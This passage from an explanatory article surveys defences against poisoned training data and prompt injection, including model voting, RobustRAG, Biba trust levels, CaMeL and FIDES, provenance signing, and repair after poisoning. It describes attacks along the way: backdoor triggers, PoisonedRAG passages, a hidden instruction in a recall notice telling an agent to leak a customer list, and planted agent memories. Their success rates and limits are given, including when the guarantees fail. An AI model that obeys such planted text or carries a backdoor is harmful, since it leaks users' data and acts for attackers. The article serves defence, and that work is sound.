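Voting did much better against an actual attack than the guarantees suggested. The researchers corrupted about 10% of the examples so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen person, company or topic. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but no more than 5.7% of the time on the group of 20 models.

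These guarantees cover only the training that follows pretraining. The 500 copies in the first experiment started from the same pretrained model, so if someone had planted a backdoor in that model, all 500 could have inherited it and voted the same way.

### Voting on retrieved passages

The same idea works on the documents that a chatbot fetches, without extra training. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question once from each passage and a program combines the answers. One method collects the keywords from each answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final reply from the rest. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a false passage that repeats "oat cakes" fifty times adds at most one to the count for that phrase. The other method has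 the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token, so no passage can contribute more than 1 to a token's total.

The main tests assume that the attacker controls one passage out of ten. On 100 questions about recent news, the keyword method with Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. It guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the false passage contained. The guaranteed share was 71% when the questions were multiple choice, so a choice from a list is much easier to protect than a free answer.

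The method did better than its guarantee against two known attacks. Prompt injection succeeded in 66% of attempts on the undefended system and 15% on the defended one. False passages written by the PoisonedRAG method succeeded in 80% and 15% of attempts, respectively. The defended systems took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer. The defence reduced quality more in longer texts. Biographies written by the same model scored 78 out of 100 without the defence, but 65 with the keyword method and 71 with the probability method. Xiang and colleagues did not test questions that require facts from several passages, where reading each passage separately should do the most harm.

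The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are false, and PoisonedRAG usually plants five texts. The guarantee was also never meant for subjects that hardly anyone has written about. With the hot-dog page, the other nine passages would contribute nothing, so the false one would determine the answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines passages through their embeddings, also uses a low share of false passages in its default test, one out of eight.

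A system could give some sources more weight than others. *ReliabilityRAG* favours documents with higher reliability scores and still proves limits on what a few corrupted documents can do. It also handles long answers better than earlier methods. But somebody has to supply the scores, and the proof offers little protection if an attacker's page gets a high score.

### Levels of trust

Voting treats every document as equally suspect, while an older approach sorts data by how much its owner trusts it and controls where each kind can go. Kenneth Biba developed this approach for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977).

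The report distinguishes direct sabotage, such as writing into a protected database, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program uses false data supplied by someone else. Passwords and permissions can stop direct sabotage, but to stop indirect sabotage a system must track, at every step, where each piece of information originally came from and how it arrived. Biba's best-known rule keeps trusted data from depending on less trusted data by giving each program and each piece of data a trust level. A program may read only data at its own level or above, and may write only to data at its own level or below.

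A supermarket could put its list of blocked products at the high level and web text at the low level. The program that maintains the list could then not read web pages, and the program that summarises web pages could not change the list. Biba also described a more flexible rule, in which a program may read low-level data but drops to the low level after doing so. It can keep working but can no longer change the list.

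Neither scheme suits language models well, because a web page that a model has read may influence anything it writes next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore uses two models (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts values from untrusted text but cannot change the plan. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each action, such as sending an email, the software checks the tags against a set of rules and allows or refuses the action.

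Suppose an employee asks for the batch numbers in a recall notice to be sent to the store managers. The plan is to open the notice, extract the numbers, look up the managers in the company directory and send the email. If the notice contains a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to a stranger, the model that extracts the numbers may follow it, but it can only return a strange value in place of a batch number. If the attacker gets an address into the recipient field, the address's tag shows that it came from a web page, and the rules block the email. Limiting the assistant to approved tools would not give the same protection because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an assistant with permission to send email can still send private data in a plausible message.

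FIDES, a Microsoft system also from 2025, applies similar labels for trust and secrecy. It can store untrusted text under a name so that the planning model can pass the text on without reading it.

Such a system can't do everything that an ordinary assistant can. An employee who says "do whatever Anna's email asks" wants the email to determine the plan, which the design prevents. The assistant must then refuse, ask for approval, or follow instructions from an untrusted text. Writing the rules also takes work, because someone must decide which sources may supply which values for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a further, technical weakness. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

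Anything derived from an untrusted page, such as a translation or an extracted fact, is also untrusted. In a knowledge graph built from the open web, nearly every entry would be labelled low-trust, and a strict rule would leave the graph unusable for anything important. The owner would then have to promote some entries to the high level, and the protection would depend on how carefully they did so.

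Labels can also be wrong from the start. For example, a system that trusts every message labelled as coming from the user would also trust a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button.

### What a label cannot show

A correct label restricts what a text can influence, but the text can still be false. Suppose the recall notice contains no hidden instruction but gives the wrong batch number. The second model extracts the number as written, the software tags it as coming from a web page, and the rules let it through because they allow web pages to supply batch numbers. The store managers then remove the wrong batch.

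The company could allow only the food regulator's site to supply batch numbers. This would stop the forger, but an error by the regulator would still get through, and a true warning that appeared first on the manufacturer's site would be delayed. A similar rule might help the data agents that accepted forged policy documents in about 80% of attempts. If a supplier's upload could never change how the company calculates revenue, the forgery would have much less effect. This is an inference, because none of the tests on those agents included such a rule.

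MITRE's report acknowledges the limitation at the outset. It compares a system's integrity to a person's, which means keeping consistently to a standard, whether or not the standard is good.

### Proof of origin

Trust labels depend on accurate information about where data came from, so they need provenance records. For a fact in a knowledge graph, a useful record would include the address of the source page, the time of collection, a hash of the page, and the name and version of the program that extracted the fact. If the page was translated or summarised before the fact was extracted, the record needs to include that step too.

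An attacker who can replace a file can often replace its published hash as well. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key could have made it. To sign a dataset of a million files, a publisher can sign one list of their hashes.

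In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies published guidance on AI data security that advises organisations to track where their data comes from and to digitally sign the original data and later revisions. If everyone who changes a dataset signs the change, an investigator can find out whose account added a false record.

A valid signature shows which key signed a notice, but not whether the notice is true. If the regulator signs a notice that wrongly gives "March" instead of "May", the signature is still valid. A forger can also sign a false notice with the forger's own key, and software that checks only whether a signature is valid will accept it. The paper in Cureus that described bixonimania did come from that journal and its named authors, so perfect provenance would have confirmed the paper's source but not shown that the disease does not exist.

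Provenance can help people check accuracy by letting them trace a record to its original text and, when a source turns out to be unreliable, identify which records need a closer look. They still have to compare the text with an independent source.

Most of these defences are easier to apply to a company's own files than to the web, where few pages carry a signature. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 studies, lists provenance and tracing among the areas that still need research.

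### Correcting everything that came from a bad record

Versioning means keeping earlier states of a dataset instead of overwriting them. Suppose the forged recall enters the knowledge graph on the 3rd and somebody notices it on the 20th. The owner can compare versions to find out when it arrived, then roll the graph back to the 2nd. This removes the forgery, but also the genuine facts added since then. With provenance records, the owner can instead delete only what came from the forged page. Rolling back is the better choice when nobody knows how much the attacker changed.

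Either way, the graph is only the first stop. The owner has to follow the forgery into everything made from it.

| Item made from the forged notice | Repair |
|---|---|
| A fact that no other source supports | Delete it |
| A fact that a genuine page also supports | Keep it, but remove the forged page from its sources |
| A Spanish translation of the notice | Delete it |
| A monthly count of food recalls | Calculate it again |
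| The supermarket's list of blocked products | Remove the entry and unblock the product |
| Copies in other companies' databases | Warn the companies |
| A model trained on the graph | Retrain it, or try to correct it |

The first step is to block the source, because if the owner cleans the graph while the crawler is still collecting the forged page, the false claim will be back the next day. Keeping a record of the deleted claim also helps, because software can then reject it when it returns from a partner's database. An agent's memory needs the same treatment, since an agent that has acted on a planted memory may have saved its own record of doing so.

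The search depends on complete records. If one program in the chain saved its output without recording the input, everything derived from that output appears unconnected to the forgery. A search for similar wording may find some of it, but not translations or totals, which contain none of the original words.

### Why a model is harder to repair

Deleting a row removes a false fact from a table, but a model has no equivalent entry to delete. During training, each document slightly changes many of the model's internal values, and each change depends on the values left by earlier documents. By the end, the forged notice has helped shape values that the model also uses for other purposes, so its effect can't simply be subtracted, even by someone who knows exactly which document was false.

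The sure way to undo the effect of a false document is to retrain the model without it. That may take minutes for a small spam filter, but for a large language model it could cost far more than the error does. If developers know when the model was trained on the document and kept a copy from before then, they can resume from that copy, but they must still repeat all the training that followed.

A cheaper option is to train the finished model further on correct examples. This nearly eliminated a planted mistranslation when the clean dataset was large, but it left backdoors in database assistants and did not significantly reduce the harm in poisoned medical models. Testers also can't easily tell whether it has worked, because they can check only the questions they think of. Chen and colleagues list verifiable forgetting, a way to prove that a model no longer reflects certain data, as an open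 research area.

Splitting the training data makes this repair easier too. In Levine and Feizi's method, each document affects only one classifier, so the owner can remove the document and retrain only that classifier. With 500 parts, this takes about a five-hundredth of the original training. The owner has to split the data before training, though, and accept lower accuracy and slower answers.

The owner can replace a faulty model's past output only if each label, translation or summary was saved with a record of which model version produced it.
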